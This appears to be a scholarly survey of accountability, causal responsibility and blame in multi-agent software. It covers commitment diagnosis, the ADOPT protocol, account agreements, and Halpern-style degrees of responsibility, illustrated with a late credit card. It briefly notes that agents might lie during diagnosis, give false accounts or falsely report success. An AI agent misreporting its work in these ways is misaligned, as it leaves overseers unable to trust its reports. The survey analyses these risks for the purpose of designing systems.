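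They differ more in the records they require. An event-calculus monitor, like Fornara and Colombetti's, needs a full record of events. The 2012 procedure and Comodo can use records split among the agents along the chain, as long as those records together include every relevant event. Plan diagnosis handles gaps best because it tracks several possible histories at once, although it too assumes that its observations are correct.

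The commitment methods are most vulnerable to dishonesty. Kafalı and Torroni assume that agents always cooperate and tell the truth during a diagnosis, but their procedure gives a late debtor a reason to lie. If Amazon learned of Federico's payment on day 3 and let the order wait, it could claim to have heard only on day 5. The diagnosis would then be a misalignment, and Federico would be asked to wait longer. He could not disprove the claim from his own records, because the message went from the bank to Amazon. An investigator would need the bank's log.

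An agent can also refuse to answer or have stopped running. The procedure cannot continue past an agent that does not respond, so the investigator learns only where the chain of answers ended. In Kafalı and Torroni's test software, each agent also commits to reply truthfully, within a set time, to a request for a diagnosis.

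## Accountability

Kafalı and Torroni's diagnosis works only if agents answer when others ask what went wrong. Accountability is the general relation behind the duty to answer. One agent, the account-taker, may require another, the account-giver, to explain its conduct in a stated matter, and may then judge that conduct. The questions are limited to that matter, so a client's right to ask the bank about a late card does not entitle the client to ask about other customers.

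Scholars define the word in many ways. Cranefield and Oren mention a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. There is more agreement about the process, which they describe in three phases taken from Schillemans, a scholar of public administration:

- *Information.* The account-giver reports what it did and how things turned out.
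- *Debate.* The account-taker assesses the report and asks for more, and the account-giver answers questions and defends its conduct.
- *Judgment.* The account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides whether to impose a sanction.

Besides sanctions, Cranefield and Oren list redress, compensation and steps to prevent a repetition as possible outcomes of judgment. In the credit-card case, the bank might refund the client's fee as compensation and set itself a one-day limit for confirming requests to protect future clients.

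Accountability has two old roots. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Auditors, meanwhile, checked the books of estate stewards against fixed standards. An auditor can largely follow rules, whereas an assembly may have to debate what good conduct would have been. Most formal work on accountability among software agents resembles the audit.

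### Responsibility, transparency and liability

Managers often separate responsibility from accountability with a RACI matrix, a table of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. The responsible people do the work, and several may share it. Exactly one person is accountable and has the authority to approve or refuse. Those consulted have relevant information, and those informed receive news of the result. A matrix for the credit card might look like this:

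| Activity | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the request | Bank clerk | Bank's card manager | Client | Office |
| Print the card | Office | Bank's card manager | Bank clerk | Courier |
| Deliver the card | Courier | Bank's card manager | Office | Client |

The manager is accountable for all three activities without ever touching the card. Accountability is a relation between the manager and the people who may demand an explanation, but the matrix has no column for those people and treats accountability as a position that somebody holds.

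Transparency means making information available, which a bank can do without answering to anyone. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientist Jonathan Fox, who distinguishes three capacities of an institution. If the bank only publishes its tracking data, the client can see that the office printed the card on day 7. If the client can also demand an explanation, new information may come out. Fox counts this ability as a soft form of accountability. The hard form also requires the power to sanction or compensate.

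Liability means facing the consequences attached to an outcome or to breaking a rule. It does not require an explanation. If the bank's contract grants the client a fixed sum for each day the card is late, the bank owes the money even if nobody asks why. Conversely, a clerk may have to explain the delay to the manager without owing anyone anything.

### Computational accountability

A group at the University of Turin has worked longest on building accountability into multi-agent software. *Computational Accountability*, a 2016 workshop paper by Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, proposed that software should trace, evaluate and communicate accountability, much as a panel of auditors would.

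Their example shows why this is difficult. Jim hires Ted to paint a room white and turns down a rival painter, Bill. That night, Bill paints the white walls black. Ted now needs twice as much paint and cannot fulfil his commitment to Jim, but he could not have foreseen the change. Jim may have left the door unlocked. Bill caused the problem but has no agreement with either of them, so a system that checks only commitments would leave him out.

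The paper also sets the standard that any such system should blame every faulty agent and no others. Causing the outcome is necessary for blame but not enough, because an agent's contribution may be too indirect to matter, or another agent may have spread the false information that led to the outcome.

In 2016, the group held that an agent might turn out to be accountable even if nobody had identified it in advance, but by 2018 it wanted agents to be accountable only for what they had expressly accepted.

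### The ADOPT protocol

A weakness in how JaCaMo assigns goals to role holders prompted the change. *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2018) describes a man called Giacomo who hires companies to build a house. After a company has taken the role of plumber, he adds a goal of installing air conditioning and assigns it to that role. The company has no plan for this, so the goal fails. Nobody is clearly accountable, because the company could not have anticipated the goal, Giacomo was allowed to add it, and the platform had no information about what the company could do.

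ADOPT (accountability-driven organisation programming technique) is a protocol meant to prevent such cases. It rests on five principles, which the group considers necessary but not sufficient:

1. All dealings that may give rise to accountability take place within one organisation.
2. An agent can join the organisation only by taking a role defined in it.
3. Before taking a role, the agent must know all the powers that come with it.
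4. An agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted.
5. An agent must be able to state the *provisions* it needs to achieve a goal, and the organisation may accept or reject them.

The protocol has two phases. In the first, an agent adopts a role.

| Sender | Message | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Invites the agent to take a role and lists its powers | None |
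| Agent | Refuses, or proposes itself | A proposal creates C1 |
| Organisation | Rejects or accepts the proposal | Rejection makes C1 expire; acceptance detaches it |
| Agent | Reports that it has adopted the role, or has failed to | Success satisfies C1 and creates a C2 for each power; failure violates C1 |

C1 = C(agent, organisation, proposal accepted, every C2 created)

C2 = C(agent, organisation, C(agent, other, power used), power used)

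C2 covers the agent's promises to third parties. Suppose the courier's role gives it the power to rebook deliveries. If it promises a client that it will rebook one, it also owes the rebooking to the organisation.

In the second phase, the agent and the organisation agree on a goal.

| Sender | Message | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Invites the agent to achieve the goal | None |
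| Agent | Refuses, or proposes to achieve it given certain provisions | A proposal creates C3 |
| Organisation | Rejects or accepts the provisions | Rejection releases the agent from C3; acceptance creates C4 |
| Organisation | Requests the goal | Detaches C3 |
| Agent | Refuses or agrees | Refusal violates C3 and releases the organisation from C4; agreement satisfies C3, detaches C4 and creates C5 |
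| Organisation | Reports that the provisions are in place, or that it could not supply them | Success satisfies C4 and detaches C5; failure violates C4, and C5 expires |
| Agent | Reports that it has achieved the goal, or has failed | Success satisfies C5; failure violates it |

C3 = C(agent, organisation, provisions accepted and goal requested, agent agrees)

C4 = C(organisation, agent, goal requested and agent agrees, provisions reported in place)

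C5 = C(agent, organisation, provisions reported in place, goal reported achieved)

With this protocol, the plumbing company could have refused the air conditioning job, or accepted it with the provision that the walls be built first. If Giacomo accepted the provision and the walls never went up, he would violate C4 and be accountable for the failure. If the walls were ready and the company did nothing, it would violate C5.

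Baldoni and colleagues argue, using a temporal logic, that every commitment created under ADOPT can still be satisfied or released. This rules out dead ends in the protocol, but agents may still break their commitments. A false report of success would also be accepted, as in ordinary JaCaMo, because the consequent of C5 is a report and not the goal itself.

### A courier that accepts an impossible deadline

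The fifth principle has a consequence for agents that promise too much. Suppose that on day 7 the bank asks the courier to deliver the card by the end of day 8, although no courier could make the journey in under two days. The courier could refuse, or it could ask the bank to pay for a place on that evening's flight, which would make the deadline feasible. Instead, it agrees without asking for anything, and the card arrives on day 10.

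The courier is accountable for the failure under the fifth principle, because "by voicing its provisions, it declared an impossible goal possible". An agent that needs no help would be accountable too, since in the group's software it still proposes a dummy provision that is always true.

This is a sensible default, because the courier knows its routes and the bank cannot inspect them. It might also have prevented the original delay. If the bank had asked the courier on day 4 to meet the client's deadline, a careful courier would have refused, or agreed only if the office printed the card by day 5.

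The principle is harder to defend when a deadline is feasible but something unexpected happens. In *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021) mention a parcel that cannot arrive because a fallen tree blocks the only road. A courier is unlikely to list "no fallen trees" among its provisions. If it doesn't, a strict reading of the fifth principle holds the courier accountable for the failed delivery.

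The 2018 paper also gives reasons to excuse the courier. It acknowledges that people take stable background conditions for granted without writing them down, and it excuses agents that had no control over events, such as a bank teller who hands over money during a robbery. But ADOPT has no message for a condition that nobody stated, so its records would show only that the courier violated C5.

The principle is more plausible if "answer for" means "explain" rather than "take the blame". The courier would owe the bank an explanation, and the fallen tree would be a good one. If the bank had known all along that one day was too short, the courier could point that out too. Baldoni and colleagues also expect the protocol to isolate the fault, either to an agent that agreed to a goal or to an organisation that assigned one without agreement, but the messages alone do not support that conclusion.

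### From finding fault to passing on an explanation

Punishing a courier who is delayed by a blocked road does not clear the road, so the Turin group later concentrated on getting an explanation to an agent that can act on it. *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, 2019) uses accountability to help organisations handle exceptions, and *Accountability in Multi-Agent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2023) develops the approach into a full model.

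Its central element is the *accountability agreement*, AA(x, y, r, u). Once the requesting condition r holds, the account-taker y may ask the account-giver x to explain the task u, and x must do so. The agreement does not commit x to performing u. Each agreement has one or more *account templates*, which fix the form of the account so that both agents know what to expect.

The agreement is inactive until r comes true, and then becomes ready. When y asks for an account, the agreement becomes engaged, meaning x is now obliged to provide one. Once x does, the agreement returns to ready, and y may ask again.

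An account is a sequence of events relevant to the task. The model interprets it using a logic of workflows with three operators: a · b means that a must happen before b; a ∧ b means that both must happen, in either order; and a ∨ b means that at least one must happen. Removing each event as it occurs leaves the *residual*, the part of the workflow still to be done. A residual of ⊤ means the workflow is complete. A residual of 0 means it can no longer succeed, and an account that leads to 0 is evidence of a *perturbation*, the group's term for an abnormal situation that disrupts the task.

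The logic deals with order and not with dates, so a deadline has to appear as an event. The bank's task could be:

confirm · print · deliver · day 8 ends

After the bank confirms the request and the office prints the card, the residual is "deliver · day 8 ends". When day 8 ends without a delivery, the residual becomes 0, because the two remaining events can no longer happen in the right order. The account (confirm, print, day 8 ends) is therefore evidence that something went wrong. Without the deadline in the workflow, the delivery on day 10 would complete the task, and the account would show no problem.

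### How agents combine accounts

An agreement is of little use if the account-giver cannot find out what happened. The model therefore separates the *normative dimension* of accountability (the right to ask and the duty to answer) from the *structural dimension* (the ability to answer). An agent can give an account of a task if it is itself responsible for the task, or if it receives accounts from others that cover every part of it.

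The 2023 article illustrates this with a bakery, whose workflow is (knead ∧ heat oven) · bake · sell. Mike kneads the dough, Bart heats the oven and bakes, and Sheila sells the bread. Harold, the owner, does none of this, but he must be able to account for the whole process to any customer who has placed an order. He can do so if each employee accounts to him for their own part.

The agreements form a tree. Harold's agreement with the customer is at the top, agreements about parts of the process are below it, and every branch ends in an agent that is responsible for a single step. The tree combines the accounts of steps that run in sequence or in parallel, and for alternative steps it collects the different ways an account could arise. Baldoni and colleagues prove that such a tree has a chain of accounts for every part of the workflow. For example, if the customer asks about the baking, Bart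 can tell Harold, and Harold can tell the customer.

Colleagues can also use these chains when nothing has gone wrong and nobody is under suspicion. For example, Sheila sets the price of bread based on the type of flour, but she doesn't know which type was used. Once Harold authorises her, she may ask Bart, who may ask Mike.

The theorem guarantees that a channel for accounts exists, but not that the accounts are true. The group calls the accounts sound because they come from the agents responsible for the work, who should know what happened. But an agent who knows what happened may still give a false account, as when a baker who burned the bread blames the oven.

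### Recovering from a failure

An account of a perturbation can trigger a *recovery strategy*, a workflow made up of the events in the account followed by a recovery event. The designer adds it to the original workflow as an alternative:

original workflow ∨ (events in the account · recovery event)

If Bart reports that the oven is broken, Harold can schedule a repair. Baldoni and colleagues prove that a workflow extended in this way still ends in an acceptable state when the perturbation occurs and the recovery succeeds. They also prove that the account can reach the agent in charge of the recovery if the right agreements are in place.

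"Acceptable" means only that the designer provided for this ending. In the bakery example, the workflow counts as complete once Harold has scheduled the repair, although the customer has no bread. The bank could recover from a missed deadline by issuing a temporary card, but it would still have violated its commitment to the client. The strategies also cover only perturbations the designer thought of. A recovery may itself go wrong and need a further strategy, so the designer has to stop adding strategies at some point.

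### The model in JaCaMo

The group extended JaCaMo so that designers can include accountability agreements in an organisation's specification. One of its examples returns to building a house. Preparing the site has to come first, so a failure there would stop the whole project. The designer specifies the following agreement.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task concerned | Preparing the site |
| Requesting condition | The site preparation has failed |
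| Account-giver | The site contractor |
| Form of the account | An error code |
| Agent that must act on it | The engineer |

When the preparation fails, the agents proceed as follows:

1. The contractor marks the goal as failed. Standard JaCaMo has no operation for this, so the group added one.
2. The platform obliges the contractor to explain. Nobody has to ask, because the agreement treats the failure itself as a request.
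3. The contractor sends an error code for either flooding or archaeological remains.
4. The platform obliges the engineer to carry out the treatment that matches the code.
5. After a flood, the engineer has the water removed and marks the failure as resolved, so that building can continue. If there are remains, the engineer has them removed and resets the goal, so that the contractor tries again.

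This arrangement lets the contractor, when it cannot solve a problem, report it to an agent that can. In ordinary JaCaMo plan repair, each agent must deal with its own failures.

*Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) applies an earlier version to a factory cell that presses metal plates. When a delivery of plates is late, a robot asks the feed belt how many are left. The robot runs at 70% speed if there are five to ten plates and at 30% if there are two to four, and stops if there is only one or none. Although the feed belt has done nothing wrong, its account keeps the cell from halting abruptly.

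In all these examples, the account-giver is an honest agent that has run into a problem. The 2023 article states explicitly that its account-givers "are not rule violators". Nobody asks the contractor whether it should have drained the site before the rain. The model is much better suited to getting a project moving again than to finding out whether somebody neglected a duty.

### Accountability as a requirement

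Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh start from the relation between people and organisations rather than from a shared task. In *The Thing Itself Speaks* (2014), they observe that established methods of specifying software support traceability, the ability to tell who performed an action, but not one party's right to call another to account. In the credit-card case, the trace identifies the bank, the office and the courier, but it does not show that the client may question only the bank.

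Chopra and Singh's remedy is to write accountability into the requirements that engineers draw up before they build a system. *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems* defines an accountability requirement as one that makes one principal accountable to another for a conditional expectation. The paper expresses such requirements as commitments, authorisations and prohibitions. For the credit card, the requirement would make the bank accountable to the client for delivering the card within seven days of a request.

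This looks almost the same as the bank's commitment because, on this view, accountability comes with the norms that hold between principals. An agent is free to violate an expectation, but the other party may then ask why. The client needs no separate agreement about explanations, whereas under the 2023 model the client may ask only if a designer has written such an agreement.

Baldoni and colleagues object that a right to an explanation is useless if the other party cannot supply one. A bank that receives no reports from its courier would be accountable to the client but have no explanation to give. One could reply, in defence of Chopra and Singh, that the bank should have demanded reports when it hired the courier, and that its failure to do so is no concern of the client's. This reply is convincing when the parties are separate businesses, but within a single organisation it makes more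 sense to plan the reporting lines in advance.

### What debate adds

Cranefield and Oren consider both approaches incomplete. They argue that norms and commitments matter for accountability but do not capture all of it. They find the Turin model's treatment of the information phase practical and well founded, but the model assumes that agents are broadly alike, share a view of the task and can settle a matter with a single list of events. In an open system, agents may come from different organisations and have different knowledge, plans and norms, so an agent that receives a list of events may have more questions than before.

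They illustrate this with an invented earthquake-relief mission, in which a human operator supervises robots and drones from several countries. A ground robot sets out to deliver supplies, but a rescue robot is blocking the narrow route, so the delivery robot agrees to a one-hour detour. On the way it meets debris that is not on its map. Another robot needs several more hours to clear it, and the condition of the wounded becomes much worse.

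The operator asks the delivery robot for its path and then why it did not take the direct route. The rescue robot confirms that it was there on a high-priority rescue. The operator accepts this, asks about the later delay and is told about the obstacle. The operator then asks why the delivery robot did not request a new aerial map. It replies that its norms allow such a request only if the mission's priority is above 5 and the map is at least a day old. The priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old.

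The robot had followed every norm, but the norm itself was faulty. A list of events would not have revealed this, because the important fact was an omission by the robot, caused by a rule the operator had not thought to check. The operator lowered the age limit for maps to one hour, told the drones to survey the area more often, and sent a large drone with the urgent supplies.

One of these remedies causes the next failure. To make time for the extra surveys, the operator postpones the drones' maintenance, and a few days later several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor asks for an account, finds that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician, and makes such consultation compulsory. An agent can thus be an account-taker in one relation and an account-giver in another, and a remedy can need as much scrutiny as the original failure.

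Cranefield and Oren warn that remedies also accumulate. In the same scenario, a drone's battery check ignores the cold, probably because the drone came from a warm country, so the drone falls from the sky. The operator makes every drone adopt a new check, although perhaps only drones from warm countries needed it. Cranefield and Oren compare this with universities that respond to each mistake by requiring more paperwork from everyone.

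### How far the Turin model could go

Defenders of the Turin model could reasonably reply that an account need not be a bare list of events in practice, because a template can require reasons. In one of the 2023 examples, two truck drivers share a delivery, and if one is late, the other may ask why and which roads to avoid. The account-taker may also ask repeatedly, since the agreement returns to its ready state after every answer. A designer could therefore build a simple debate from several agreements, one each about the route, the delay and the map. The Turin group also has theorems and working software, whereas Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda and a fictional case.

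The reply works for systems with one designer and familiar kinds of failure, such as the factory cell. It works less well for the earthquake mission, because somebody would have had to foresee the question about the map, which the operator thought of only after hearing about the obstacle. The debate also produced a new norm, and the 2023 model is not designed to change norms. Baldoni and colleagues regard the two aims as complementary, which seems right, since a debate can start from the first account that their model reliably provides.

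Programming the debate is the harder problem. Cranefield and Oren want a dialogue protocol that allows "why" and "what if" questions, so that an account-taker could ask what the robot would have done under a different norm. They suggest large language models might advise on debates, judgments and remedies, but say researchers would first need to test them and reduce their tendency to make things up.

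### When to ask, and what to keep

Asking for an account takes effort, so an account-taker has to decide when it is worthwhile. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi driver who estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport. If the trip takes 25 minutes, the passenger has no complaint, even if 20 was possible, because the driver only had to perform adequately. If it takes 31 minutes, the passenger could ask for an explanation but would probably not bother, unless the extra minute meant missing an expensive flight.

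Bad luck complicates the judgment because no agent can guard against everything, yet accountability would mean little if every account-giver could blame chance. Human institutions often appeal to best practice. A city that builds its storm drains for a once-in-20-years flood can more easily defend itself after a once-in-a-century flood if other cities build to the same standard. A courier delayed by a fallen tree could likewise argue that no courier keeps a second route open for every address. Cranefield and Oren leave open how an agent should represent best practice and how it should change after a failure.

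An account-giver also has to keep records before it knows what it will be asked. Cranefield and Oren recommend that it record the state of the world at each decision, the options it considered, the reasons for its choice, and the result. This is much more than the messages and actions in an ordinary trace, and some of it may be confidential if the agent works for several parties. Cranefield and Oren doubt that there is a provably correct choice of what to record, and expect organisations to set norms for it.

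The client in the credit-card case would want to know why the bank waited three days before confirming the request. The bank may have been checking the client's credit, or the request may have sat unread. Unless the bank made a record of its own during those three days, its explanation on day 9 would depend on someone's memory, and the client could not check it.

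## Causal responsibility, blame and the power to prevent

An investigator can use a counterfactual test to find out whether the bank's three-day wait made the card late, whatever the reason for the wait. The test requires a model of how the arrival date depends on what each party did. Benchmarks for failed runs of language-model agents use a similar test to define the decisive error.

### Structural causal models

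A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses the example of a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. If either event is enough to start a fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD). *Exogenous* variables, such as the weather conditions that produce lightning, get their values from outside the model. The equations determine the other variables, which are *endogenous*.

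Each equation works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. Lightning makes the forest burn, but a fire started another way does not make lightning strike. To find out what would have happened without the match, one makes an *intervention*, which means setting MD to 0, leaving the other equations unchanged and recalculating FF. If lightning struck, and either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the forest still burns.

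Under the simplest test, A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. This test gives odd answers when other events would have been enough to bring about B. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* describes an election that a candidate wins 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so no vote passes the test. In another of the paper's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's throw also fails the test, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

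Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive definition. Roughly, A is a cause of B if both happened and B would have depended on A under some *contingency*, meaning a change to other variables. If five voters had switched sides, each of the six remaining votes would have been decisive, so all 11 votes are causes. Suzy's throw is a cause because whether the bottle broke would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown. A cause must also contain nothing superfluous, which rules out "Suzy threw and sneezed".

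In a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, this reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause too. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle fixes this. The definition also requires a cause to produce its effect under the contingency even when other variables keep their actual values. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so his throw does not meet this condition. An investigator who leaves out a variable can therefore count an agent as a cause when the agent made no difference.

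### Degrees of responsibility

It seems wrong to hold each voter in an 11–0 victory as responsible as each winning voter in a 6–5 victory. Chockler and Halpern capture the difference with a number:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent's action. An action that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 victory, every winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 victory, five other voters would have to switch first, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

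A high degree means only that little else would have had to change for the agent's action to be decisive. The degrees are not shares of a total, so they can add up to more than 1. In the close election, the six winning voters have degree 1 each, which adds up to 6.

The credit-card case needs one equation. Let q be the day on which the bank passes on the request, p the days the office takes to print the card, and d the days the courier takes to deliver it:

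arrival = q + p + d

In the actual case, the bank passed on the request on day 4, and printing and delivery took three days each, so delivery was complete on day 10. Suppose the bank could have passed on the request as early as day 1, and printing and delivery can each take one to three days. The table shows the effect of making one or two of these steps as early or as fast as possible.

| Change | Arrival | In time for day 8? | In time for day 5? |
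|---|---|---|---|
| Bank only | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 | Yes | No |
| Office only | 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 | Yes | No |
| Courier only | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | Yes | No |
| Bank and office | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Bank and courier | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Office and courier | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | Yes | No |

With the card due on day 8, any one of the three could have prevented the delay, so all three have degree 1. If the bank had promised the card by day 5, each party's change would have prevented the delay only in combination with one other change, so each would have degree 1/2.

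The result does not single out the bank in either case, because the equation treats a day lost at the bank like a day lost on the road. The equation also leaves out the commitments, which entitled the office and the courier to take three days each. The bank's delegation counts as faulty only in light of those commitments. Halpern reviews a refinement that takes into account what is normal. An investigator could use it to count three-day printing and delivery as normal, but this would add the commitments to the model as assumptions about what is normal.

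### Blame

Degrees of responsibility assume that the facts are known. For Chockler and Halpern, *blame* also depends on what the agent believed before it acted. They define an action's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility:

blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in situation s) × (probability of s)

An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility across all the situations it considered possible. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10.

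Under this definition, the courier can be blameless. Suppose that on day 7 the courier believed the client could wait until day 10. In every situation it considered possible, a three-day delivery would have been on time, so its degree of blame is 0. If it had assigned probability 1/4 to the true deadline of day 8, its degree of blame would be 1/4. By the same reasoning, the office can also be blameless.

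The bank knew the client's deadline, so its blame depends on how quickly it expected the others to work. If it expected them to take three days each, its blame for waiting until day 4 is 1. If it considered one, two and three days equally likely for each step, three of the nine combinations would make the card late. An earlier request would have prevented the delay in all three, so the bank's blame is 1/3. An optimistic bank bears less blame for the same conduct, although its commitment to the client does not change.

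An investigator can also ask what the agent should have believed. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Given what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have checked because the danger was well documented, and on that view the degree of blame is high. A client's lawyer could argue that the courier should have asked when the card was due, though it would be more natural to say that the bank should have told the courier.

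Blame can change again if it is based on the agent's beliefs after the event. Suppose a farmer sprays a field, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before anyone falls ill, the expected cost of the spraying is $30. If the neighbour then catches a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that it would not have happened without the spraying, so the farmer's degree of blame is now 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. By the same method, the courier's blame would rise to 1 once it learned of the client's complaint. Different legal theories have used the beliefs an agent had, should have had or formed afterwards, so a figure for blame means little unless the investigator specifies which beliefs it uses.

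Chockler and Halpern do not present either measure as a theory of moral or legal responsibility. Their definitions leave out most of what matters about intentions and do not weigh an action against the alternatives. American courts do not always reduce one wrongdoer's liability when another contributed. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it, each has degree of responsibility 1/2. If Billy cannot pay, the owner may still recover the full $100 from Suzy.

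### Team plans

Investigators rarely have a causal model to hand, but they may have a plan. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, give a way to turn one into the other. A team plan lists the tasks, the agent assigned to each task, and the order in which agents must perform them. The central equation is:

performed(t) = enabled(t) ∧ intends(a, t)

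Agent a performs task t if t is enabled and a decides to do it. A task is enabled if agents have performed a set of tasks that establishes all its preconditions, and no other task has since undone one of those preconditions. In the paper's example, one contractor lays cables for traffic signals and another surfaces the road. Surfacing the road too early would make it impossible to lay the cables, so the plan puts surfacing last.

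Alechina and colleagues use a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, in which several omissions can form a single cause. If a plan needs two tasks and nobody performs either, the cause consists of both omissions. An agent's degree of responsibility is m/k. In a simple case like this one, k is the number of omissions in the cause and m is the number that were the agent's. (In general, k also counts any variables that one has to hold fixed to reveal the dependence.)

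Suppose the road plan also has a preparatory task, which the surfacing contractor must finish before the cable contractor can lay the cables. The surfacing contractor does neither of its tasks, and the cables are never laid. Nobody can observe whether the cable contractor would have done its part. If it was willing, the surfacing contractor's two omissions are the whole cause, and the cable contractor's degree of responsibility is 0. If it was unwilling, there are three omissions, and its degree is 1/3. Alechina and colleagues suggest assuming that agents intend to do their tasks unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under that assumption, the cable contractor has no blame.

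This approach could single out the bank, because a plan specifies who had to do what. Suppose the plan for the credit card had required the bank to confirm the request by day 2. The bank missed that deadline, so in the model it never enabled the later tasks on schedule. If the office and the courier are presumed willing, the bank would have degree 1 and they would each have degree 0. But the three commitments set no deadline for confirming the request, and a plan that only required the parties to confirm, print and deliver would have succeeded on day 10.

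Plans also make the calculation easier. The equations for a team plan are *monotone*, meaning they contain no "not". If there is only one way to enable each task, they are also *conjunctive*, meaning they contain only "and".

| Type of model | Is this a cause? | Is the degree of responsibility at least 1/k? |
|---|---|---|
| Any structural model | Dᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Monotone | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
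| Conjunctive | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

Polynomial time means the work grows manageably with the size of the model. No known method is fast on every NP-complete problem, and the two classes in the top row are at least as hard. An investigator could therefore check a long plan quickly if each task can start in only one way, but the calculation might become impractical if the plan has many alternative routes.

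### The power to prevent

A different approach holds that an agent has *strategic responsibility* for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome. A strategy is a rule for what to do in each situation that may arise. Bulling and Dastani (2013) analysed such responsibility for coalitions as well as individuals. In *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, an agent is to blame only if it was involved freely and knew that the result would be harmful.

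Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, give an exact definition. A group is responsible for an outcome that has occurred if it meets two conditions:

1. At some point in the history, the group had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did.
2. No smaller group within it had such a strategy.

The strategy must be *uniform*, meaning that an agent does the same thing in any two situations it cannot tell apart. A burglar who does not know a safe's code has no uniform strategy for always entering the right code.

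In the credit-card case, all three parties meet both conditions. The bank could have guaranteed a timely card on day 1, the office on day 4 and the courier on day 7. The courier's ignorance of the client's deadline does not excuse it here, because a one-day delivery would have been on time whether the deadline was day 8 or day 10. This definition considers whether the agent knew how to prevent the outcome, whereas Chockler and Halpern's blame depends on whether the agent foresaw it.

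Researchers disagree about how much an agent must know about its own strategy. Suppose the courier had a choice of two roads, could not find out which one was blocked, and took the blocked one. The courier is responsible under Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition, because "take the other road" is a uniform strategy and would have worked. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) also requires a coalition to have known that it had a strategy and what that strategy was, so the courier would be blameless. Baier and colleagues reach the same result by requiring the strategy to work in every situation that the agent could not rule out. The stricter rule is more plausible for assigning blame, since the courier could only have guessed.

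Causal and strategic responsibility are closely related. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), one can translate a causal model into a game in which Baier and colleagues' causal responsibility matches the simple counterfactual test exactly. But Karimian, Khan and Lespérance prove in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* that the two can differ under their own definitions. In their framework, doing nothing is never an actual cause, so a doctor whose absence lets a patient die has strategic responsibility but did not causally contribute to the death. A prison guard who loads the gun that another guard fires did contribute causally.

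This matters for the bank, whose fault was a period of inaction. In a structural model, waiting is a value of a variable like any other and can be a cause, whereas Karimian and colleagues would have to treat it as a matter of strategic responsibility.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose two robots can close a floodgate only by pushing together. Neither pushes, and a warehouse floods. Neither robot alone could have prevented the flood, so each fails the simple counterfactual test. Under Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition, the pair is responsible but neither robot is individually. This is an instance of the problem of many hands. When a group is responsible but no individual is, there is a *responsibility gap*.

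Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each robot a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because its push would have made a difference only if the other had pushed too. Alechina and colleagues reach the same figure by treating the two omissions as one cause. This fills the gap, but the result can seem harsh, since a robot that was certain the other would not push still has a degree of blame of 1/2, even though pushing alone would have been useless. But if that certainty were an excuse, both robots could use it, and neither would be to blame for a flood that they could easily have prevented together.

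The lake that three people poison, where two doses would have been enough, has the same structure. Each person has degree 1/2, because one of the others would have had to hold back before that person's dose made a difference. Under the strategic definition, any two of the three could have saved the lake by holding back, so there are three responsible pairs. The definition counts two strangers as a group even if they had no way to communicate, and it is doubtful that such a pair deserves blame.

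Yazdanpanah and colleagues show how uneven the members' contributions can be with an example in which four leaders visit a king, each carrying a pill. N's pill contains 1 gram of poison and E's contains 3. W's contains 3 grams of an antidote and S's contains 5. Each gram of antidote neutralises a gram of poison, but 4 leftover grams of either substance will kill. All four drop their pills into the king's wine, which leaves 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies.

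No leader alone could have guaranteed the king's survival. The minimal groups that could have done so are S paired with any one of N, E or W, and the trio of N, E and W. For example, if W had added the antidote and S had not, at most 1 gram of poison would have remained.

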